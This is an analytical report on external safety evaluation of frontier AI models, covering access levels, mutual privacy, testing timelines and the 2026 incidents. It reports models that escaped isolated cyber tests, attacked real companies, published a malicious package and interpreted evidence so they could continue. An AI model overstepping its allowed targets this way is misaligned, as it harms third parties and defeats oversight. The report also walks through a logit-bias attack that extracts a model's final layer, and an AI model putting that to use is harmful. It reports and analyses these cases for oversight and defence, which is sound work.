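1. Dailymotion put data on a secure server, including each video's title and tags and how strongly its algorithm recommended the video.
2. The company gave outside researchers mock data so that they could write and test their code.
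3. The researchers proposed to study whether the algorithm favoured suggestive videos, and submitted their code with an explanation.
4. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run on the real data.

The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. They never saw the data, which spared both sides an extensive legal review.

LinkedIn opened about 70 million rows of data from its recommendation system to remote queries, according to OpenDP. The pilots used OpenDP's software for differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can use them to learn about one person. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that researchers completed audits at LinkedIn and Dailymotion. Beers and Toner mention a similar collaboration with Twitter but give no findings from it.

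The pilots show that a company can answer an outsider's question about confidential data without handing the data over. They are weaker evidence about frontier models, because the researchers studied records of the algorithms' recommendations, not their internals. Noise can hide one user among millions, but there is no equally simple way to hide a model's weights, because they affect everything the model produces.

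The method may be most useful for a different kind of AI evidence, logs of real conversations. Beers and Toner suggest that researchers could analyse these logs to see, for example, whether a chatbot gives toxic replies. The logs would show how a model behaves with ordinary users, which evaluators struggle to learn when a model can recognise their tests. They would also contain users' private conversations, the kind of data differential privacy was designed to protect.

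### What an interface can leak

An interface can reveal part of a model even if it never returns the weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20 in total.

The attack relies on how a language model chooses its next token. The model first turns a prompt *p* into a list of *h* internal numbers, *g*(*p*). Its final layer, a table of weights **W**, then converts them into a score for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary:

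scores = **W** · *g*(*p*)

Because *h* is much smaller than *l*, the scores can't vary freely. If *h* were 2, every list of scores would be a mixture of the same two lists. An attacker can therefore find *h*, the width of the model, by counting how many lists she collects before each new one is a mixture of those she already has. On an open model with a width of 2,048, the team needed slightly more than 2,048 lists. The lists also reveal **W**, apart from an unknown *h* × *h* transformation.

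Commercial interfaces didn't return full lists of scores. OpenAI's showed log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a "logit bias" to make chosen tokens more likely. Researchers used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five and compared each with the token that had originally been most likely. They repeated this across the vocabulary to reconstruct the full list. They also recovered the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed, and estimated that extracting the whole final layer of one version would cost about $2,000. They didn't extract that layer because they wanted to keep the weights secure.

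OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The researchers say the changes resembled the defences they had proposed, but don't specify what each company did. These defences included removing the bias function, adding noise to the scores, and refusing any request that combined the bias with log-probabilities. Refusing such requests would make the attack about ten times more expensive but wouldn't stop it, because an attacker can reconstruct the scores from the bias alone.

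These defences affect evaluators too. AL2, the middle of the three access levels, includes log-probabilities and control over how the model picks tokens, which could provide the combination that made the attack cheap. AL3 includes raw token scores, so an attacker would not have to reconstruct them. A developer can still offer these functions to a few known evaluators. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* suggests deterring extraction with legal agreements, and perhaps using software that recognises the systematic queries extraction requires. The agreements would not deter a thief using an evaluator's stolen login, so the developer would need the software as well.

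The attack recovers only the final layer, and Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend it to the others. In a model with a trillion parameters, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 16,384, that layer would hold about 1.6 billion weights, or 0.16% of the total.

### How much data would have to leave

How well a cap on outgoing data, such as those RAND suggested, would limit leaks depends on what the interface returns.

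Suppose a thief has taken control of the server and hides the weights in the model's answers. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most 17 bits. A terabyte of weights contains 8 trillion bits and would fill about 470 billion tokens. The thief would need 129 years to extract the weights through an account limited to 10 million tokens a day.

Internal data is much bulkier. The figures below are illustrative and assume a model with 100 layers, each producing 16,384 two-byte numbers per token.

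| What the interface returns | Data per token | Tokens needed to reach 1 terabyte | Time at 10 million tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 17 bits | 470 billion | 129 years |
| Activations from one layer | 33 kilobytes | 31 million | 3 days |
| Raw scores for the whole vocabulary, at two bytes each | 200 kilobytes | 5 million | 12 hours |
| Activations from all layers | 3.3 megabytes | 305,000 | 44 minutes |

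An evaluator can receive a lot of data without being able to steal the model. A terabyte of activations, for example, contains the results of calculations made with the weights, and she can't load those results onto another computer and run the model. The table shows how quickly someone could smuggle out the weights if they could already read them and disguise them as ordinary output.

Smaller amounts of data can also do harm. Bucknall and Trager point out that a rival can cheaply improve a weaker model by training it on a stronger one's answers. Ordinary text is enough for this, and the rival needs less than a terabyte. The number of accounts matters, as it does with RAND's quotas. A thief who controlled 1,000 accounts could finish in 47 days instead of 129 years.

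Caps therefore work well against someone trying to extract a whole model through a text interface, but they offer little protection if the developer returns full activations at the same speed. The developer would also need other ways to detect people who copy the model's abilities from its answers.

### Evaluators' own secrets

All these methods protect the developer, but they can expose the evaluator. *Ensuring mutual privacy* defines the problem using *P*, the information a party wants to keep private, and *R*, the information it requires, with the subscripts *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when *P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> are both non-empty, meaning that each side needs information the other wants to hide. For example, the evaluator may need activations that could reveal the model's design.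 The developer needs to know that the evaluator is following the agreed rules, and the easiest way to check is to read her queries, which contain the test she wants to keep private.

Evaluators hide their questions partly because a developer could train on them, even by accident. Some questions, such as those that draw on sensitive government knowledge about cyberattacks, are also dangerous in themselves. The test method may need protection too. Volkswagen, for example, sold cars whose software recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls properly only during the test. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

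Evaluators can ask developers not to store their queries, and some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention". But evaluators have no evident way to check that developers keep this promise. The makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set.

Code submission gives evaluators the most flexibility of any method that withholds the weights, but it also reveals the most about their work to the developer. The developer's staff have to read the test itself before approving it to run, whereas with an ordinary interface they could read the evaluator's questions but might not.

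It can be useful for evaluators to reveal some of their methods to the developer. After the evaluator now called METR tested one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. *Ensuring mutual privacy* argues that developers could achieve much of this by giving evaluators more access and information, even if the evaluators then spent time rediscovering what the company already knew. This seems right when the developer has a stake in the result. But if both sides just want to find faults, an evaluator may gain more by discussing her method and withholding only the test questions.

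A neutral intermediary could see the secrets of both the developer and the outside testers, and tell each side only what it needs to know. The developer would have to give up some control to the intermediary, and both sides would have to trust it. Hardware enclaves might remove much of the need for that trust, if they can run a large enough model.

### Who approves the request

Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands. He answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, including a minimum level of access for researchers. He also argued that publishing a model's weights wouldn't distribute power as widely as people assume, because being able to use the model doesn't give people a say in how others use it. This is a reasonable defence of keeping the weights private, but it doesn't help a researcher whose request the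 developer has refused.

Companies can refuse research requests even when the technology works. Beers and Toner note that companies could reject any question in OpenMined's deployments, and they want legislation to protect important research that a company would rather decline. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of the company's own research could weigh the benefits and risks of each project. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends an access programme with independent mediation.

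An independent body could also run the infrastructure. Shevlane proposed a central hub that would host models from many developers, partly because university labs and other small developers may not be able to afford their own systems. Its staff could apply the same access rules to every model. But the hub would need protection strong enough for the most valuable model on it, because a thief who broke in might be able to steal every model.

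## Has tighter security narrowed outside scrutiny?

A developer that turns down an outsider's request for access may be protecting its weights, hiding its methods from rivals, hurrying to release the model or saving its engineers' time. Anyone who blames tighter security for weak outside testing therefore has to show both that scrutiny has narrowed and that security is the reason.

Scrutiny narrows if fewer evaluators get access, if they get less time or see less of the model, or if they lose the freedom to report what they find. One of these can improve while another worsens. In autumn 2026, a few METR staff gained nearly the same access as an Anthropic employee, while the UK's AISI did not get its usual early access to a new Claude model.

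Developers also use the word "security" for different aims. It can mean stopping thieves from copying the weights, keeping a model from breaking out of a test and attacking real computers, or stopping customers from using the model for crime. The dispute over deep access is mainly about theft, so a developer's decision to cut access for fear of misuse is only weak evidence in that dispute.

The best evidence that tighter security has reduced outside testing would be a developer refusing access over a specific security risk, then restoring access once it had dealt with that risk. A security measure can't explain short testing periods that came before it. If a developer admits one evaluator and turns away another that is equally secure, security is probably not the reason. A developer's own explanation is not enough, because a developer that rushed testing may prefer to cite security.

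### What evaluators received

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack post by miclchen, collects the testing periods that developers and evaluators had published. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the figures warrant some caution. System cards, in which developers describe a model and its tests, list more testers. The table uses Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*. For the models of September 2026, it relies on three press reports: Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) and IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A dash means that a detail is missing, not that evaluators received nothing.

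| Model and release | Outside testers | Time allowed | Access and information | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | An earlier version of the model | – |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR, Apollo, UK AISI, CAISI and five others | Three weeks for METR | A version without safety filters or without refusal training, at the deepest | No tester had more than three weeks of continuous access |
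| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo | Under a week | An early snapshot for AISI | Anthropic described "fairly short notice" |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI, CAISI | 8 days for AISI; a one-week window for CAISI | A pre-release snapshot, with full written reasoning, for AISI | CAISI's window included at least 2–3 days of attempts to provoke failures |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI, CAISI, Apollo, Andon Labs | 3 working days for AISI; a one-week window for CAISI; under 12 days for Apollo | Two successive versions for Apollo | Apollo gave no formal assessment |
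| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | UK AISI | – | – | Release to selected organisations only |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, Apollo | 8 days for SecureBio | Two pre-release versions for SecureBio | – |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | METR; later UK AISI | – | Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards for AISI | Mythos 5 restricted to selected organisations |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | UK AISI | – | Simulated cyberattacks | – |
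| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Some US organisations, but not UK AISI | – | – | No public reason for leaving AISI out |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI, US government | – | Simulated cyberattacks for AISI | US review procedure unpublished |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | US authorities, according to press reports | – | – | White House reportedly asked Anthropic to keep it from AISI until the US had reviewed it |

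These periods are short. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks, and AISI had three for Opus 4.6. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. This fits the view of Charnock and colleagues that evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed.

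It is less clear that testing periods have been getting shorter. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from 7 days for GPT-4.5 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. AISI had 8 days with Opus 4.5 and 3 working days with Opus 4.6. In 2024, OpenAI's outside experts tested GPT-4o over roughly two and a half months before its launch, but nobody has published how long any one of them had. miclchen's list also leaves out models without a published testing period, so it may not be representative.

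Some evaluators told Axios in July 2026 that they now had days to study a model where they used to have weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Several testers often shared a single connection with a query cap, so they reached the cap before they could run a large test. Such caps can be a security measure, and RAND recommends them from SL3 upwards, but the sharing looks more like the result of a shortage of computing power or of staff to set up accounts.

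Their other complaints had little to do with the developers' security. One client wanted EquiStamp, a testing company, to build a harder hacking benchmark from unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Buying 20 of them for a benchmark would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running it.

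Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed the short periods, the limited connections and the expensive benchmarks to companies giving access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. This could also affect what the public hears, because evaluators who hope to test a company's next model have a reason not to complain publicly.

### Restricted release

Anthropic's limits on who could use Mythos Preview kept it from criminals, but also from the academics and independent researchers who rely on ordinary customer accounts. By June, more than 150 organisations could use Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Many of them presumably wanted to find weaknesses in their own software with it and had little reason to look for any in the model.

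Outsiders can still test these models to some extent. Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can buy, runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 but blocks some work in cybersecurity and biology. A researcher with a Fable account can test how the model behaves with ordinary users and try to get past its filters, but she can't measure what it would do without them. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of what customers might do with it, and a developer would have the same reason to restrict a release even if its weights were perfectly safe from theft.

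AISI had normally been exempt from such restrictions. It tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had limited that model to selected organisations. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, which IT Pro reported was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit.

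Security could be the reason. A few weeks earlier, AISI had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests, and Anthropic may have wanted better containment before sharing a stronger model. But the Financial Times reported that Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to similar organisations in the United States, and British officials suspected a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Ticong points out that nobody has explained why Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 differently from Mythos 5.

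The US government had a clearer role later that month. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico's sources said the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. According to Kelly, a senior official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But the British Cabinet Office said AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier in September. If the policy did cover every new frontier model, the US government either applied it unevenly or finished some reviews early.

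The administration reversed its position within weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would be able to test the latest models. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The reversal came too late for AISI to test Opus 5.5 before its launch. AISI can still look for faults, but the developer can no longer fix them before customers start using the model.

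The official quoted by Politico cited the companies' nationality and did not suggest that AISI might leak a model or let someone steal it. Government security policy reduced outside scrutiny in this case, but an evaluator could not have prevented that by protecting its computers better.

### The halt of July 2026

Anthropic's pause in cyber testing is the clearest case of a developer stopping outside evaluation and giving a security reason at the time. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs for similar behaviour. It began on 23 July and that day found signs that Claude had reached the internet from tests meant to be isolated. It immediately stopped all cyber evaluations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day it had identified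 three incidents, all involving test environments run by its partner Irregular.

Anthropic resumed its own tests first. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, states that outside testing of pre-release models had also resumed, but gives no date. The halt for outside evaluators therefore lasted at most 39 days. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* reported that Anthropic had not specified when the pause would end, although the company's post says it had already ended. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* put the length at "several weeks", a phrase Anthropic used for a pause in some of its training.

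The halt covered only tests of hacking ability, not, for example, tests for biological risks or deception. But it probably took up much of the period in which evaluators would have tested Mythos 5.1's hacking abilities, because the model launched on 1 September, the day after Anthropic announced that outside testing had resumed. Without a date for the restart, outsiders can't tell how much of that time they lost.

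Outside testing resumed under new rules. They apply to every organisation that runs cyber tests on pre-release Claude models with reduced safeguards:

- Tests run in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the model itself, and the evaluator checks this before each evaluation.
- The evaluator first has the model look for ways out of the environment, under close human supervision.
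- Someone confirms that the task can be solved, because models often look for forbidden routes when there is no permitted one.
- Every prompt states which targets and actions the model may use.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes out of bounds.

These rules make some tests harder to run. A small evaluator may struggle to build the isolated environment and the monitor. A model that reads a list of permitted targets has one more clue that it is in a test. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first have to work out whether they can reliably catch and stop a model that goes beyond the agreed targets. Anthropic acknowledged in July that internet access makes tests more realistic and called for a wider discussion of how to weigh that realism against the danger.

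One of the rules requires more openness, however. An evaluator can't monitor a model's reasoning unless the developer lets her read it.

Anthropic paused the tests to keep its models from attacking other people's computers. It says its own security played no part in the July incidents and that the tests ran on equipment with no access to its sensitive systems. The halt shows that a security failure can interrupt outside testing within a day, but it isn't evidence that protecting the weights requires keeping evaluators out.

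### Where access has grown

Evaluators gained other kinds of access while companies were tightening their security. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that evaluators "rarely — if ever" received a model's written reasoning, its internals, its training data or even basic documentation. There were exceptions. In late 2025, AISI could read the full reasoning of a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, though not that of GPT-5. According to Ticong, Anthropic had also given government researchers models from several stages of development, information about its internal security and data on its safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says their work "materially improved the security of our systems". Anthropic was describing its own partnership, but its account is hard to reconcile with the idea that such access mainly weakens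 security.

The incidents of summer 2026 led to still deeper access for outsiders. Anthropic planned to give METR every transcript from its three incidents and let it query the models involved. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let outside researchers work at its offices for six days. In September, OpenAI promised to let outsiders assess models during training, but Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company named no partners and set no terms.

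OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as partners in November. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the project. No outside tester in the table is known to have received training data or source code. So the failures that stopped outside cyber tests in July had, by the end of the year, led the companies to give outsiders more access, though only to a handful of organisations.

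Security work can also give evaluators more time. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay its newest model for six weeks while it improved safeguards against misuse and unauthorised actions, and would restrict its employees' use of the model (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Six weeks is about 30 business days, compared with the Code's minimum of 20. If evaluators can use the model throughout the delay, they may have longer with it than METR had with GPT-5.

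### Models that stay inside the lab

Outsiders can't ask to test a model they don't know about. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) gives the example of an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition months before the company planned to release anything like it. Every commercial model goes through a period when outsiders don't know it exists.

Tests timed for a public release can miss much of the danger from such models. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that thieves can steal an unreleased model, employees can misuse it, and the model itself may sabotage research or try to copy its own weights elsewhere. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, similarly wrote in July 2026 that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests.

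*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) found that most outside evaluations had given no access to developers' live internal systems. An evaluator might test an unreleased version through an interface without learning how staff use the model or what it can reach on the company's network. The public sometimes finds out about an internal model by accident. For example, one of the three Claude models in the July incidents was an internal research model, which stopped its attack after identifying its target as real.

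Keeping a model secret helps security. METR accepts that transparency sometimes conflicts with security and that thieves are less likely to target a model they haven't heard of. But a company would often keep the model secret anyway, for commercial reasons. AI Frontiers points out that a model that speeds up research is worth more to a company if its rivals can't use it, and Google had already built a coding assistant only for its own engineers. Both motives grow stronger as the model improves, so outsiders can't tell from a company's behavior which one explains the secrecy.

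METR proposes separating the existence of safeguards from the details. A developer could test a model before many employees use it and publish its rules for deciding whether to go ahead, without describing everything the model can do. AI Frontiers suggests that CAISI could start its tests earlier. Either change would let an outsider check an internal model without revealing much about it to thieves. Academics would gain little, since they would still have to rely on what the company or the government told them.

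### Whether security was the cause

Outside testers had little time with some models even before Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in early April 2026. This counts against the simplest version of the claim that tighter security has narrowed outside scrutiny. In that effort, Anthropic cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that held weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Before then, Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5, and AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6. OpenAI gave METR only six days with o1-preview in 2024. Some earlier security measure could have played a part, but Anthropic's remark about "fairly short notice" suggests that the release schedule limited testing time.

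The April measures may still have affected evaluators later. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the accounts it removed belonged to outsiders. Most outside testers used an interface and never needed an account that could reach the weights, so removing those accounts probably affected them little. The removal could matter more to anyone who later asked to read activations. The durations that might show a change are missing for the most restricted models of 2026.

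Refusals are hard to count because developers announce which evaluators they admit but not which they turn away, and an evaluator who expects a refusal may never ask. A refusal can also have several causes at once. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". If it withholds a file, the public may never learn which of these applied. Even an honest security team may not be able to say, since a training method is both a trade secret and a target for spies.

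Concern about containing models stopped outside cyber tests for a few weeks, fear of misuse kept the strongest hacking models from most researchers, and US policy prevented AISI from running at least one early test. No developer in these cases publicly refused an evaluator because she might help someone steal the weights. Such refusals may be rare, or developers may not usually disclose them.

Developers could settle much of this question by publishing, for each model, when each evaluator's access began and ended, what the evaluator asked for, and what the company refused and why. Such a list would reveal little to a thief. Evaluators could also publish their own version, if their contracts allow it and they can risk upsetting the company.

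## Do outside evaluators make theft or misuse more likely?

Developers seldom say in public that they refused an evaluator for fear of theft, but the fear could still be justified. A thief might get the weights by stealing an evaluator's login or bribing her. Outside testing could also do harm even if no one steals the weights. Someone might use an evaluator's account to get help that the public version of the model would refuse to give, or her own test might go wrong and the model might attack other people's computers, even if everyone involved is honest.

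Stolen weights, misused accounts and tests that go wrong call for different defences. A developer can stop misuse of an account by closing it, but it can't undo the theft of its weights. Guarding the weights doesn't prevent a test from going wrong, because the model stays on the developer's servers and the tester has permission to use it.

### How RUSI's experts rated the risks

The most complete public account of these risks is a May 2026 study for RUSI by Hurel and colleagues. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts in total, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff from frontier labs. Google supported the project and has an interest in its findings because outsiders want to test Google's models. The study covers access to closed models by evaluation companies and independent researchers, but not by government regulators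 or law enforcement.

It sorts the risks into seven categories and adds "weaponisation", the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome.

| Risk | What happens | Main controls proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy by taking the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers (distillation) | Systems that block exports; session logs; staff screening; a duty to destroy data |
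| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Interfaces limited to the agreed test; review of query patterns |
| Model manipulation | Someone plants a backdoor, poisons the training data or removes safety controls | None listed separately |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets past the safeguards | Isolated fine-tuning; limited testing periods; agreed rules for disclosure |
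| Accidental exposure | A mistake reveals sensitive information | Tools that detect data leaks; security training; a duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | An attacker gets hold of an evaluator's login | Hardware security keys; minimal permissions; a security assessment before access begins |
| Access persistence | An account stays open after the test and an attacker uses it | Logins that expire automatically; checks for dormant accounts |
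| Weaponisation | Someone uses the model to cause harm | Vetting; tiers of access; prompt reports of dangerous capabilities |

The study also proposes hardware enclaves to protect the weights, and makes developers responsible for all the technical controls, including those against stolen logins. But a developer doesn't run the evaluator's laptops or email, so much of the protection depends on the security assessment and on the joint standards that the study recommends.

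Hurel and colleagues then rated how much each kind of access would help with each kind of harm. "High" means the attack would be significantly harder without that access. "Medium" means the access gives real help but isn't the main route, and "low" means its contribution is small or indirect. A dash marks a combination they didn't rate.

| Access to | Theft | Recon-struction | Manipu-lation | Jailbreak | Weapon-isation | Accidental exposure | Stolen login | Access persistence |
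|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, read | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals, write | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
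| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools and systems | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Write access, which lets someone change the model, has the worst ratings. A jailbreak normally ends with the session, but a backdoor in the weights remains and affects everyone who later uses the model. This danger is serious if an outsider can alter the version customers use, but much less so if the outsider fine-tunes a separate copy that the developer deletes after the test. The table puts both cases in the same row, although the middle of the three access levels already includes fine-tuning. The study's list of controls also has no entry for manipulation, the danger most specific to write access. The closest control is isolated fine-tuning, which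 is listed under jailbreaks.

The table lists read access as a high theft risk because it includes reading the weights, and anyone who copies the weights has an exact replica of the model. But the same row covers activations, which can't be run as a model. Apollo's request would therefore fall under "high" even if Apollo's interface could never return a weight.

Plain queries are among the least risky kinds of access overall. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, queries average 1.9, compared with 2.6 for write access. Only configuration and test data have lower averages, at 1.8 each. These averages are rough because they treat every harm as equally bad. Queries rate high for jailbreaks and medium for theft, but ordinary customers can attempt both once a model is on sale. In 2025, OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's models by querying them repeatedly.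 An evaluator with a customer's access to a released model therefore adds little risk. She adds more if she can query an unreleased model or one without safeguards, but the table doesn't rate those kinds of access separately.

All the ratings are expert judgements informed by published research and known incidents. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. The ratings describe how useful each kind of access would be to an attacker, not how often attacks happen, so a combination could deserve its "high" even if no one had ever tried it. An earlier matrix, in *How Does Access Impact Risk?* from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), also relies on expert opinion, gathered through working groups, interviews and a survey, so it can't show whether these ratings are right. To check them, developers and evaluators would have to record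 what goes wrong in real tests, as the RUSI study recommends.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where anyone could download it. Two US senators later criticised Meta for failing to restrict access. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection, but don't identify who uploaded the files.

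The leak of Meta's model weights is the best example for people who would admit very few outsiders, because the weights leaked after Meta shared them for research. But Meta had given the researchers copies. If they had used the model through an interface on Meta's servers, they would have had no file to upload. Meta's arrangement with these approved researchers was also looser than a contract with a professional evaluator who tests a model before release. The leak is strong evidence against handing out weights, but much weaker evidence against letting evaluators use a model remotely.

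### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

The closest known case of misuse through an evaluator's account involved Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They used the login of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

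The group also had to find the model. According to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*, they guessed its online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models and from details in a data breach at Mercor, an AI training and recruitment company. If the contractor's permission covered only those other models, the account had more access than it should have. Restricting the account to the models under test might have helped. A hardware security key would not have, because the person who held the login was part of the group.

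Most of this account comes from one unnamed person, although Bloomberg also saw documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no breach beyond that environment. None of these reports claims that the group took the weights. The group reportedly avoided using the model for hacking tasks to avoid being noticed. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group had used the model continuously since its release and still had access.

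Someone with permission to do evaluation work was reportedly part of the cause. But that person worked for a commercial contractor, and CBS News describes Anthropic's vendors as companies that help it develop its models. An independent evaluator such as METR has a different job and more reason to protect its reputation for being trustworthy. A security team may still worry about both, because each has a login that an attacker could use.

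Attackers have already targeted METR. In March 2026 they stole one of its API keys and used up a substantial amount of credit, according to METR (2026). In May, attackers searched its public-facing systems for weaknesses and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. It called both near misses and increased its spending on security.

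The stolen key gave access only to public models, so the thieves got little that they couldn't have bought. A key to an unreleased model without filters would have been far more valuable. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems in October. An attacker who broke into METR after that could hope to gain much more than in March, so METR has reason to keep this access separate from its ordinary accounts.

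### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, Claude models attacked real organisations during tests in environments that Irregular had built for Anthropic. Each model was doing a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which it had to break into another machine and find secret information. According to its prompt, the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reported this misunderstanding.

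Anthropic described three incidents in July. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, obtained login details and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January that involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found nothing else as serious.

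These tests did not put any weights at risk of theft by an outsider, and Anthropic says that none of the models in its first three incidents tried to copy itself out. Irregular helped cause the incidents because it built the environments, but Anthropic shared the misunderstanding, wrote the prompts and ran the models without their usual filters. Anthropic also acknowledges that both companies could have prevented the attacks by checking the connections or watching the logs. All four incidents came from one partner's environments, so they show that this particular arrangement failed repeatedly but are weaker evidence of how often evaluators in general make this mistake.

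The models' own behaviour made the mistake more damaging. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models apparently thought their targets were simulated. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The same model could have done the same damage if Anthropic's employees had run the test in a poorly isolated environment.

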